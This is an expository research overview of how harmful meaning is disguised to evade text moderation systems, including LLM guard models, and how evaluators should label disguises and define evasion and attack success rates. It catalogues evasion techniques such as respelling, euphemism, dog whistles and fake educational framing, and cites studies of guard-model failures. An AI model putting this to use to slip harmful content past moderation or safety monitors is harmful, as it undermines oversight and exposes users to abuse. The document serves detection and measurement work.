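# Semantic evasion of text classifiers: how harmful meaning is disguised without trigger words, and how to measure it

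## What text classifiers look for and how disguised meaning gets past them

Semantic evasion is the rewording of harmful or deceptive text so that people still understand it but an automatic moderation system no longer flags it. A mostly harmless example is "unalive", which users of TikTok and other platforms write instead of "kill" or "die" because they believe the platform's software hides or penalises posts containing the plain words. Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill "unalive"*, describes people saying "unalived" aloud in ordinary conversation, where there is no software to avoid. Dash also grants that the ban may exist only in users' beliefs, since hardly anyone is willing to test it by typing the plain word.

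Lexical evasion, an older trick, changes a word's spelling but keeps it recognizable to readers, as in "seggs" for "sex" or "v4cun4" for *vacuna*, the Spanish for "vaccine". A program that undoes common substitutions can often recover the original word. Semantic evasion leaves no altered word to recover. For example, anti-vaccination groups on Facebook renamed themselves "dinner party" or "dance party", using ordinary words spelled correctly. "Unalive" is a borderline case because it is a single new word that a platform can quickly add to a list of banned terms. A hint or a calmly worded argument contains no such term to ban. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) places respelling and implication in one broad category of coded language and notes that methods built around altered spelling cover only part of it.

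Here, a detector is any system that labels a text as violating a rule or not. Tools that detect AI authorship address a different problem, since they try to determine who wrote a text rather than what it means. Platforms rely heavily on detectors: TikTok reported removing 150 million videos between July and September 2024, 120 million of them after an automated flag. A trigger word is a word or phrase whose presence alone raises a detector's harm score.

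### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a word list. A program compares each post with a set of forbidden strings and blocks or blanks out any match. Because it checks only for the string, it also flags harmless text. Forum filters have put asterisks in the middle of "assistance" and "classical", and spam filters have stopped mail that mentioned the English town of Penistone.

Lengthening the list does not help much. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran a published lexicon of offensive words on English sentences from HateCheck, a public test suite for hate speech detectors. They chose harmless sentences that look hateful, such as replies that quote an insult to reject it, and hateful sentences that contain no slur, profanity or open insult. The lexicon flagged 52.7% of the harmless sentences and missed 60.7% of the hateful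 ones. Restoring very common words to the list reduced misses to 45.7% but raised false alarms to 70.2%. Many of the lexicon's correct flags came from the names of groups, such as "gay" and "black", which also set off the false alarms.

A trained classifier learns from examples rather than from a handwritten word list. People label thousands of texts as harmful or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts a statistical model until its output agrees with their labels. The model learns to use whatever features separate the two groups. If sensitive vocabulary appears mostly in the harmful texts, vocabulary is the easiest feature to learn, and the classifier ends up with what is in effect a longer, better weighted word list. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes this as a keyword shortcut and tries to prevent it by training on about 156,000 harmless "twins", texts with the topic and vocabulary of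 a harmful category but an innocent purpose.

HateCheck's original results, which Sabadin and colleagues recount, illustrate the shortcut. Four detectors classified harmless profanity ("a great fucking idea") almost perfectly, but they were right only about 18% to 40% of the time on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, insults that their targets have adopted for themselves. Sabadin and colleagues' explanation is that the classifiers learned to make an exception for friendly swearing, which is common in harmless training text, but not for friendly slurs, which are rare in it.

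The reverse failure occurs with words that were not in the training data. Firoozfar and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, 44.8% of which contained a coded expression. They tested a simple word-counting classifier only on posts whose keywords were absent from its training data. It classified 68.1% of these posts correctly, while labeling every post as uncoded would have scored about 55%. Three large language models, given brief instructions and four examples, scored 78.5% to 82.2%.

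That advantage is the reason to use the third kind of detector, the prompted language model. The operator gives the model a written policy and the text, and the model returns a verdict. Some operators use a general-purpose model, and others use a "guard model" trained specifically for moderation. Google's guard model ShieldGemma computes its score from the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether the text breaks the policy. In principle, a prompted model can consider the whole meaning of the text, so paraphrasing should make little difference.

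In practice, wording still matters a lot. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. WildGuard, one of the guard models, flagged every reclaimed use. The test was a somewhat unfair measure of WildGuard, because its developers designed it to screen requests to a chatbot, not free-standing posts. Still, a 100% rate suggests that context had little or no effect on its decisions.

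In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) separated surface wording from intent more directly by asking general-purpose models to apply one criterion at a time. On a collection of public comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 91% of the texts that were unsafe by their surface wording and 25% of those that were unsafe by their author's hostile intent. GPT-5.2 flagged 94% and 33%. The gap was smaller on a dataset that OpenAI had assembled for moderation research, where Gemini flagged 87% and 80%. The answers counted as correct came from a formula applied to a third model's ratings. For intent, they matched the dataset's original labels, recast to fit the criterion, only 75% of the time.

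Guard models differ in how much they depend on trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test on harmless prompts that contained one, two or three phrases typical of prompt injection (hiding instructions in a language model's input). The false alarm rate of the guard model Granite rose from 1.77% with one such phrase to 10.62% with three, while ShieldGemma raised no false alarms at any count. The groups were small (Granite's rise amounts to roughly ten extra prompts), but the contrast is enough to show that dependence on trigger words has to be measured separately for each detector.

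### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most classifiers and many guard models return a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which they flag a text. Suppose a platform has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are harmful and 900 harmless. With the threshold at 0.7, the detector flags 60 of the harmful comments and 18 of the harmless ones. Its miss rate, the share of harmful texts it fails to flag, is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless texts it flags, is 18 out of 900, or 2%. If the platform lowers the threshold to 0.5, the detector flags 80 harmful comments and 90 harmless ones. The miss rate falls to 20%, but the false positive rate rises to 10%, and more than half of all flagged comments (90 of 170) are harmless.

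A disguise works by lowering the score that a classifier gives a text. If a threat scores 0.82 in plain words and 0.58 after rewording, the reworded version gets past a detector with a threshold of 0.7 but not one with a threshold of 0.5. Whether the rewording evaded the detector therefore depends on a setting that the writer usually cannot see, and sometimes the evaluator cannot see it either. Chance and Chang note that OpenAI publishes the categories of its moderation model but not the threshold at which a score becomes a decision.

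Editing a written policy can have much the same effect as moving the threshold. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Scores for reclaimed uses fell by 0.13 on average, as intended, but scores for derogatory uses also fell, by 0.06. The model scored the slurs lower in general but got no better at telling the two uses apart.

Even at a fixed threshold, a request's wording affects whether a guard model flags it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) takes 647 requests at three levels of bluntness and sets each guard model's threshold so that it flags 1% of a sample of real chatbot conversations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the requests in their softest wording and 94% in their bluntest. All four guard models tested flagged more requests in the bluntest wording than in the softest.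 These rates do not show how much of the original harm remains in the softest wording.

Neither error rate means much without the other. Sabadin and colleagues ran detectors of all three kinds on their English sentences:

| Detector | Kind | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon of offensive words | Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier, threshold 0.5 | Trained classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
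| Qwen3Guard, small version | Guard model | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, large version | Guard model | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | Guard model | 60.7% | 0.7% |

PolyGuard missed almost none of the hate, but it flagged more of the harmless sentences than the word list did. The large version of Qwen3Guard did better than the word list on both misses and false positives, which is real progress against hate without marked vocabulary, at least in English. The same model missed 63.4% of such hate in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters. The harmless sentences deliberately resemble hateful ones, so none of these false positive rates would carry over to ordinary traffic.

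Sabadin and colleagues, who are affiliated with a company that builds safety systems, go further and conclude that all five detectors "still decide largely on form", because nearly all of them separate the two sets of sentences less well than native speakers do. That gap alone doesn't establish that the detectors depend on trigger words, since a detector could also do worse than native speakers because it understands the language poorly. Poor understanding seems to fit the collapse in Latin-script Hindi better.

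*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) used a different design and also found a large drop in detection, though the cause is similarly uncertain. It compared hateful posts with versions that restate the same position as a reasonable-sounding argument about safety or shared values. Average detection across twelve systems fell from 76.8% to 43.5%, and trained classifiers did worst, falling from 57.3% to 16.8%. The main comparison contains no harmless texts, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored highest. Spelling out the argument's unstated premise raised one model's detection of the most veiled texts from 23.0% to 92.4%. Su and colleagues infer that such models can recognise hostility but fail to reconstruct the reasoning that leads to it. That may be right, but the premise is typically a blunt statement that the group does harm, so a detector that relied on plain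 hostile wording would improve just as much.

### The sender, the readers and the detector

Semantic evasion involves a sender, the readers the sender wants to reach, and a detection program the sender wants to evade. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) treats the program as a bystander, based on the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation, in which speakers shape what they say for their addressees while bystanders may overhear.

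A cipher keeps out people who lack the key, though any computer with the key can process the message. By contrast, the sender of a disguised post usually wants as many people as possible to understand it, including strangers who have agreed on no code, and wants only the detector to miss its meaning. The disguise therefore has to be simple enough for a casual reader to see through at once, yet rely on something that reader can do and the detector can't. As detectors come to handle paraphrase and context more as people do, fewer disguises meet both conditions, and a sender who tries a heavier disguise starts to lose readers as well. Fillies and colleagues build their account around this trade-off. They add that how heavy a disguise can be before it loses readers depends on common ground, the knowledge that sender and readers already share, so a close-knit community can follow wording that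 would baffle outsiders.

Some disguises hide meaning from people as well as from classifiers. A dog whistle is an expression with a harmless public meaning and a second meaning known to an in-group, and its sender may care as much about deceiving the general public as about passing a filter. The three-party picture still holds, but the intended readers are now only the in-group, so a test that asks someone outside it whether the text is hateful will get the wrong answer.

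Senders usually can't see how a classifier scored their message. A TikTok user sees only that a video vanishes or draws few views, and guesses at the cause. This is why the standard definition of algospeak is wording that social media users adopt to avoid real *or imagined* automated moderation. Many of these users are not hiding anything harmful.

### From forum filters to language-model moderators

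Evasion is about as old as filtering. Early internet forums and chat rooms ran word filters, and users responded with leetspeak, which replaces letters with look-alike digits and symbols. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato et al., 2023) relays two accounts of its uncertain origin, both of which involve respelling words to avoid automated string matching. In one, hackers wanted to keep their material out of keyword searches. In the other, users of bulletin board systems, the forerunners of forums, were trying to avoid censorship.

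Respelling doesn't work for long once a platform pays attention. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Daniel Klug, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak, says that TikTok soon catches on to a variant such as "B00BS" and users move on to new codes, images or gestures. This pushes people from lexical towards semantic evasion. In 2018 the internet researcher Emily van der Nagel gave the name "Voldemorting" to talking about a person or topic without ever using the name. The word "algospeak" seems to date from 2021, and an article by Taylor Lorenz in the *Washington Post* made it widely known in April 2022. In a poll that year, almost one in three Americans on social media said they used emojis or other wording to get around moderation.

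The detectors changed as well. For years the standard trained classifier for online comments was Google's Perspective API, which publishers and platforms used to score toxicity. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will shut down after December 31, 2026, with no direct help for users who need to migrate. Chance and Chang describe platforms turning to language models in its place. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023 by treating moderation as following written instructions about a list of harm categories, and guard models such as Qwen3Guard followed in 2025. A platform can change the rules for this type of detector by rewriting a paragraph, whereas a trained classifier would need new labelled examples and retraining. But two of the four guard models that Chance and Chang audited, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, could not be steered by prompt, and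 their decision criteria were the hardest to inspect.

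## How meaning is hidden and how to label the disguises

A miss rate averaged over every kind of disguise gives an evaluator little idea of what to fix. A detector that misses "w33d" needs to get better at undoing respellings, but that won't help it catch a meaning that is only hinted at. Each test text therefore needs a label for its kind of disguise, under a scheme that two people can apply in the same way.

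Firoozfar and colleagues offer one of the broadest schemes, with 11 classes and 33 sub-classes. They sort disguises by how a reader recovers the hidden meaning from the written form, regardless of the writer's purpose or topic. A code word therefore belongs to the same class whether a support group for addicts or a drug dealer uses it. They drew candidate categories from six earlier taxonomies and from linguistic theory, then tried them on 300 posts. They added categories for whatever did not fit, such as text in a simple letter-shift cipher, and stopped when another 300 posts needed no new class.

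The disguises are fairly easy to divide into lexical and semantic by how the reader recovers the meaning, though the scheme itself does not divide them this way. The reader decodes a lexical disguise by undoing a change to the letters or sounds of a particular word, and a semantic one by knowing or working out what some ordinary wording stands for. The last column gives the number of expressions of each class in the 2,000 posts that Firoozfar and colleagues labelled.

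| Class | Example | What the reader does | Kind | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthographic transformation | "w33d" for "weed" | Reads through altered letters | Lexical | 228 |
| Phonetic substitution | "corn" for "porn" | Hears the similar word | Lexical | 365 |
| Formal compression | "DV" for "domestic violence" | Expands the short form | Lexical | 382 |
| Formal encoding systems | Pig Latin | Applies the decoding rule | Lexical | 138 |
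| Conventional sign reassignment | "420" for cannabis | Recalls a learned meaning | Semantic | 194 |
| Morpho-lexical encoding | "covidiot" | Recognises the word's parts | In between | 68 |
| Referential alias encoding | "The Rock" for Dwayne Johnson | Identifies the person or thing | Semantic | 32 |
| Semantic circumlocution | "passed away" for "died" | Infers what the phrase avoids saying | Semantic | 176 |
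| Metaphor and metonymy | "snow" for cocaine | Follows a likeness or association | Semantic | 50 |
| Pictorial and symbolic encoding | A leaf emoji for cannabis | Interprets the picture | In between | 91 |
| Cross-linguistic transformation | "muerte" for "death" | Translates or changes script | In between | 13 |

The four lexical classes make up 64% of the expressions and the four semantic classes 26%. Semantic disguise isn't necessarily rarer online, though, because Firoozfar and colleagues found many of their posts by searching for known coded terms, and a hint in plain words contains no such term.

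Coinages, emoji and translation fall in between. A coinage such as "covidiot" can be understood from its parts but, like "unalive", is easy to add to a blocklist. An emoji can depict its subject, as a leaf does, or only respell a word by replacing a letter. Translation keeps the meaning but replaces the word, so how well it evades a detector depends on which languages the detector handles.

Even the clearer classes have exceptions. "Corn" belongs with the lexical disguises because the reader recovers "porn" from its sound, but it is also a correctly spelled English word, so a program that repairs spelling would not change it. The reassigned signs include a sub-class in which a harmless phrase replaces a harmful one with the same initials, so the reader recovers the meaning from letters. It is therefore safer to label each of the 33 sub-classes as lexical or semantic than to label whole classes.

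### What the reader has to know

Some semantic disguises rest on convention alone. On TikTok, "accountant" can mean a sex worker, but nothing in the word suggests this, so a reader must have learned the pairing to understand it. Anti-vaccination groups did the same when they called themselves "dinner party". A detector could learn the pairing too, but adding "accountant" to a word list would flag every mention of a real accountant.

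An alias depends on shared reference, meaning that writer and reader can identify the same person, organisation or product from it. "The bald billionaire" describes Jeff Bezos by an attribute, so a newcomer might guess it with help from the context. "The Rock" is a nickname that a reader has to know already.

Metaphor and metonymy give the reader more clues to the hidden meaning. Cocaine looks like snow, and "the bottle" can stand for the alcohol inside it. But familiar metaphors gradually become conventional. Many people learned "snow" as slang for cocaine and never had to notice the likeness. Annotators will therefore sometimes disagree about whether to label a term as metaphor or convention, and a written rule, such as choosing metaphor whenever the likeness is still visible, helps them agree.

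Readers have to infer what a circumlocution means. Firoozfar and colleagues base this class on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without saying it. Grice's best-known example is a reference for a philosophy job that mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. The reader assumes that the referee is trying to be informative, notices that the letter omits the candidate's ability in philosophy, and concludes that the candidate is no good at it, although no word in the letter means that.

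The class has three sub-classes. Periphrasis describes a thing by its use or effect, as in "the drink you can't buy until you're 21". Strategic vagueness leaves the subject open, as in "that kind of content", so readers have to infer it from the situation. A euphemism replaces an unpleasant expression with a milder one, and it usually requires the least inference of the three because most readers already know the phrase.

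*FEED PETs* (2023) distinguishes ambiguous expressions, which have a countable number of senses, from vague ones, which have a continuum of possible readings. The surrounding sentence often shows which sense of an ambiguous phrase is meant. A vague phrase may still have a range of possible readings in context, and the annotator should then record the range instead of choosing one. Established euphemisms are mostly not vague, since speakers know precisely what they mean.

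Euphemisms are often ambiguous. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (Gavidia, Lee and colleagues, 2022) collects American web sentences containing 129 potentially euphemistic terms. In these sentences, 71 of the terms appeared only in a euphemistic sense, and 58 appeared in both euphemistic and non-euphemistic senses. "Between jobs" meant unemployed in one sentence and choosing between job offers in another. Each occurrence of a phrase therefore needs its own label.

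Euphemisms can lower the scores a classifier gives a text. When Gavidia and colleagues replaced each euphemism in the same collection with its plain meaning, a sentiment classifier's negativity score rose by 54.6% on average, and an offensiveness score rose by 30.0%. These increases are relative to each text's starting score, so some of them may be tiny in absolute terms.

### Ordinary words in a misleading frame

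A writer can also leave a harmful sentence unchanged and alter the text around it. A news report can quote the false claim that vaccines contain microchips, a lesson can examine it, a comedian can mock it, a character in a novel can believe it, and a forged health notice can announce it. This surrounding frame determines whether the text reports, criticizes or promotes the claim.

Many such frames are genuine. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, applied the distinction to replies that oppose hateful or false posts. Across 1,826 pairs of post and reply, the longest run of shared words averaged 3.44 words. Informal replies often lack quotation marks to show which words are quoted.

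YouTube may keep a video that would otherwise break its rules if the video has educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context, which can include condemnation or satire. Naidu (2025) reports in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* that the company spelled out the exception in December 2025 in policies ranging from hate speech to misinformation. For the riskiest subjects, the context must appear in the video or audio itself, and "Don't try this at home" alone may not be enough.

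Such an exception gives writers a reason to fake the frame. *For Educational Purposes Only*, an article by Australia's Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI), describes three YouTube videos that opened with disclaimers against Nazism and then set Hitler's speeches to rousing music. The titles called Hitler the "Austrian Painter", a far-right alias, and most of the comments were admiring. YouTube reviewed the videos and left them up. OHPI infers the videos' real purpose from the music, the alias and the comments. The inference is convincing, but a detector given only the disclaimers would have none of this evidence. *Yuvion VL* (2026), a report on a moderation model from Alibaba, lists "educational", "news reporting" and "artistic" framing among the disguises that the model's training data covers.

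The taxonomy of Firoozfar and colleagues mostly does not cover reframing. Their annotators mark the shortest stretch of text that carries a coded meaning, but a reframed text states the harmful claim openly and disguises it with a disclaimer, a byline or a tone of voice, so there is no coded stretch to mark. Labelling such a text as circumlocution, on the ground that readers infer the writer's real attitude from context, would rely on the writer's purpose, which the scheme deliberately excludes. The reasonable-sounding arguments in SoftHateBench are equally hard to place because their hostility is spread over a whole line of reasoning.

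A separate label for the whole text solves the problem. It should record the text's claimed frame (news, education, humour, fiction or official notice) and whether the rest of the text supports it. A genuine rebuttal gives reasons against the statement it repeats. If an annotator deletes the disclaimer from a pretext, what remains is promotion. Texts with a genuine frame belong among the harmless examples, to test whether a detector wrongly flags them.

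### Dog whistles and deniability

A dog whistle is hard to label because its meaning depends on the audience. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, explain this with an earlier linguistic account in which a speaker sends a message together with a signal of what sort of person is speaking. The in-group combines the two into the coded meaning, while everyone else picks up only the message and takes it literally. "Law and order" can be a plain call for better policing, but it was also one of the phrases the Republican Party used to appeal to white Southern voters after the civil rights era.

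Dog whistles are not one of the 11 classes because they can work through reassigned words, aliases or association. Some only signal that the writer belongs to a group. An emoji used this way does not stand for a hidden sentence, so asking what it means will not give an annotator a useful answer. The labelling form therefore needs a separate entry for audience.

Deniability makes that entry hard to fill in. A speaker who is challenged can claim to have meant the literal words, and nothing in the sentence contradicts the claim. Implicatures can generally be denied this way. Grice's referee, for example, could add "I don't mean that the candidate is bad at philosophy" without self-contradiction. Two careful annotators can agree on both possible readings and still disagree about which one the speaker intended. They may be able to tell from the speaker's other posts, the forum and the date, but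 only if the sample includes them.

A word alone doesn't show whether a sentence uses it in a coded sense. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) gives the example of "soy", the name of an ordinary food, which some online groups use to imply that a person is liberal and therefore weak. *IYKYK* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts see a word with examples of its use and decide whether it belongs to a group's private language. This is a sensible way to build a glossary, but it doesn't establish whether a particular sentence uses the coded sense.

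It helps to ask separately whether a phrase has an in-group meaning and whether the writer intended it. Annotators can check the first, for example against the glossary of 340 dog whistles that Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled, which gives a sourced explanation and a real example for each. The second often has no certain answer, so "cannot tell" should be a permitted label, and the evaluator should publish how often annotators chose it.

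### How euphemisms wear out

A label that is correct today may be wrong in a few years. As a euphemism becomes the usual word for a taboo subject, it takes on the taboo and speakers replace it. *A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism* (2021) describes this cycle, which the psychologist Steven Pinker named the "euphemism treadmill". "Toilet" was once a delicate word connected with dressing, and people who now find it too blunt say "bathroom" or "restroom". "Venereal disease" began as an allusion to Venus and gave way to "sexually transmitted disease" and then to "sexually transmitted infection".

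In the middle of the cycle, people disagree about whether the word is still a euphemism. Gavidia and colleagues call such words "commonly accepted terms". One annotator considered "venereal disease" a polite substitute, while another considered it just the medical name.

Moderation is a second pressure, because users drop coded terms that platforms have learned to recognize, even if the terms still sound mild. Public exposure can also stop a dog whistle from working. In 1988 an outside group that supported George Bush for president ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on leave from prison, and critics soon denounced it as racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues tracked the voting records of the members of Congress who spoke Horton's name. In 1988 these speakers were extremely conservative on average, but the average quickly became more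 liberal, presumably because the advertisement's critics were now the ones mentioning him. A simple count of the name would have included both uses of the dog whistle and criticism of it.

Every labelled text should carry the date it was written and the date it was labelled. An expression that disguised its meaning in 2022 may be a trigger word by 2026, in which case flagging it in 2026 shows only that the detector recognises a known expression.

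### Labelling a sample

Firoozfar and colleagues had two trained annotators practise on 150 extra posts and then label all 2,000 independently. For each post, the annotators decided whether it contained a coded expression, marked the shortest stretch of text that carried the code, and finally chose a mechanism. They settled their disagreements face to face. Choosing the mechanism last matters because annotators who start from a list of mechanisms tend to find what is on it and overlook disguises that don't fit it.

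The instructions that Firoozfar and colleagues wrote for language models doing the same task would also serve human annotators. Under them, standard abbreviations such as "USA", accidental typos and names used literally do not count as coded. The hidden meaning must also concern something sensitive or likely to attract moderation. Take the invented post "The bald billionaire let 300 people go". Annotators following this rule would not mark "let 300 people go", a euphemism for firing them, because job losses are not a restricted subject. A study of euphemism in general would need a wider rule. The example also shows a weakness of marking one continuous stretch of text, since the marked stretch has to include "300 people" as well as the euphemism "let go".

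Firoozfar and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two annotators would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.852 for whether a post contained a coded expression, 0.886 for which words belonged to it, and 0.789 for its class. If each annotator found a code in about 44.8% of the posts, the share in the final labels, they would agree on 50.5% of posts by chance. A kappa of 0.852 would then mean that they actually agreed on about 93% of posts and disagreed on roughly 150.

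These figures are high, but they may overstate agreement on the semantic classes. Nearly two thirds of the expressions are lexical, and it is probably easier to agree that "w33d" is a respelling than that a remark is strategically vague. The sample also included random posts, many of which would have been easy to mark as uncoded. Gavidia and colleagues set a harder task. Each of their 500 sentences contained a potential euphemism, and five sets of labels recorded whether it was one. Pairs of annotators agreed 71.74% of the time on average, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement for any number of annotators, was only 0.415. An evaluator of semantic evasion should expect agreement closer to these levels and report it for each class. Classes as small as the 32 aliases or the 50 metaphors and metonyms need more examples before their agreement figures are reliable.

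Gavidia and colleagues also asked each annotator to write down what the phrase meant and how sure they were. The written meanings showed two kinds of disagreement. Annotators disagreed about the meaning of "freedom fighter", which some read as a person who fights for freedom and others as someone who uses violence for political ends. They all took "slim" to mean skinny but disagreed about whether it was a euphemism. Clearer guidelines can settle the second kind of disagreement, but the first may need more context or an annotator who knows the community.

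*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) labels each of 5,002 disguised texts from Chinese platforms with the type of harm, the original meaning in plain language and the rewriting strategy. Two moderation experts labelled each text independently, and a third checked the result. Recording the meaning is worth the effort because anyone who later judges whether a rewrite kept its meaning needs something to compare it with. However, a label may no longer apply after the text is translated. *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026) has annotators sort Turkish and English euphemisms by whether the other language has a counterpart with the same function, sense and use.

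### When one expression combines several mechanisms

An expression can take more than one step to decode. In "161", each digit gives a letter's position in the alphabet, which spells "AFA", short for "Anti-Fascist Action". Firoozfar and colleagues allow several labels for such cases. They instruct the models to list the mechanisms in decoding order and leave out any that are only weakly related.

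They report that 257 of 1,737 expressions (14.8%) combine mechanisms, but the true share could be higher. The counts for the 11 classes add up to exactly 1,737, whereas counting each combined expression in all of its classes would give a larger total. Either each expression is counted in only one class, or 1,737 is the number of labels rather than expressions. In the second case, there are at most 1,480 expressions, and at least 17% of them combine mechanisms. An evaluator who allows several labels per expression should state whether the totals count expressions or labels. Ordinary kappa assumes one label per item, so it is cleaner to compute agreement separately for each class, as a yes-or-no question.

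An evaluator who separates lexical from semantic evasion also has to classify expressions that combine disguises. A workable rule is to undo every lexical step and check whether the result still hides its meaning. The corn emoji becomes "corn" and then "porn", which is a plain word, so the disguise was entirely lexical. "P@ssed away" becomes "passed away", which is still a euphemism, so the text has both a lexical and a semantic disguise. If a detector misses "p@ssed away", either disguise could be the cause. The evaluator should leave such a text out of the semantic evasion count until they have also tested it with the spelling restored.

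## How an evasion rate is defined

Once every test text is labelled, the evaluator runs the texts through a detector and counts the misses. Those counts can be turned into a percentage in several reasonable ways, and researchers call most of them the "attack success rate". In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found that the term's meaning varies both between and within studies of jailbreaking (attempts to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests). They liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Adding patients wouldn't make that comparison valid, because the two rates measure different things.

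### One test, six results

Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 harmful texts and writes one disguised version of each. The detector flags 900 of the plain texts and 600 of the disguised ones. In this invented example, the texts divide as follows:

| | Flagged when disguised | Missed when disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged when plain | 570 | 330 | 900 |
| Missed when plain | 30 | 70 | 100 |
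| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

A judge, who may be a person or a model, then reads the rewrites of the 900 texts in the top row and decides whether each still carries the harmful meaning. 750 of the rewrites do, including 220 of the 330 that the detector missed.

Let N be the number of harmful texts (1,000), P the number flagged when plain (900) and M the number missed when disguised (400). Let F be the number of flips, which are texts flagged when plain but missed when disguised (330). Let V be the number of flips that keep their meaning when disguised (220), and K the number of all rewrites of texts flagged when plain that keep their meaning (750).

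| Rate | Formula | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on disguised texts | M / N | 40% | How much harmful text gets through if every sender uses the disguise |
| Rise in miss rate | M / N − (N − P) / N | 30 points | The net change that the disguise makes |
| Flip rate | F / P | 36.7% | How often the disguise saves a text that the detector would have caught |
| Accuracy after attack | (P − F) / N | 57% | How much the detector catches if senders disguise only what it would have caught |
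| Valid evasion rate, over flagged texts | V / P | 24.4% | How often rewriting a flagged text gets its meaning past the detector |
| Valid evasion rate, over valid rewrites | V / K | 29.3% | How often the detector misses a disguise that keeps the meaning |

The 40% miss rate includes 70 texts that the detector also missed in plain words, so those misses can't be attributed to the disguise. Subtracting the plain miss rate of 10% corrects for this, but the resulting 30 points are a net figure. Out of 1,000 texts, 330 were newly missed and 30 were newly caught. A rewrite can get a text caught, for instance by adding a word that the detector reacts to. If a disguise caused 100 new misses and 100 new catches, the miss rate would stay the same even though the disguise had changed 200 decisions.

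The flip rate leaves out texts that the detector missed from the start. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines attack success this way, as a share of the samples that the model first classified correctly. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) counts the same flips but divides them by the whole test set, which here would give 33% instead of 36.7%. The two rates differ more as the detector gets worse at catching plain text.

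A poor detector can also have a low flip rate. Suppose a second detector flags only 500 of the plain texts and misses 100 of those once they are disguised. Its flip rate is 20%, well below 36.7%, yet even if it newly catches 30 disguised texts, as the first detector did, it still misses 570. It has fewer flips partly because it flagged fewer plain texts to begin with. Any flip rate should therefore be reported with the plain miss rate. The miss rate on disguised texts, the rise in the miss rate and the flip rate are equal only when a detector flags every plain text.

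Accuracy after attack combines the two. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a model's accuracy after all successful alterations are applied. Since every text in the example is harmful, accuracy is the share that the detector flags. The 30 newly caught texts don't count as correct, because a sender whose plain text already gets through has no reason to disguise it. Accuracy after attack is therefore the plain accuracy multiplied by the share of flagged texts that are still flagged after the attack, 90% × 63.3% = 57%.

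Other definitions give different results. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) divides the number of correctly classified altered examples by the total number altered. That would give 60% if the evaluator had rewritten all 1,000 texts and 63.3% if only the 900 flagged ones.

Anyone promoting a new rewriting method has an incentive to headline the 40%, since it is the largest evasion figure and requires neither a plain baseline nor a judge. The detector's vendor can use the same test to report that the product still catches 60% of disguised texts. Both figures are accurate, but unlike the valid evasion rate, they don't measure how often the disguise got a harmful meaning past a detector that would otherwise have caught it.

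### Counting only the rewrites that keep their meaning

Of the 330 flips in the example, 110 lost the harmful meaning. If those texts are now harmless, counting them as evasions penalises the detector for correctly letting them through.

Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *AtomEval* how large this error can become. They studied fact verifiers, which are models that decide whether given evidence refutes a claim. They had two language models rewrite false claims to escape refutation. One claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010. Mistral-7B, a small open model, changed the year to 2007, which is correct. The verifier changed its verdict, so the usual formula counts the rewrite as a successful attack. A rewrite by GPT-4.1 also changed the verdict but kept the false date.

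Cen and colleagues calculate both the flip rate and the valid evasion rate as shares of the claims that the verifier refuted in their original wording. A flip counts as valid only if an automatic check finds that the false claim survived the rewrite. When Mistral-7B rewrote 375 such claims by dropping or weakening details, the flip rate against one verifier was 78.40% (294 claims) and the valid evasion rate was 0.27% (one claim). Compared with human labels, the automatic check erred towards accepting bad rewrites, so the low valid rate probably isn't due to the check being too strict.

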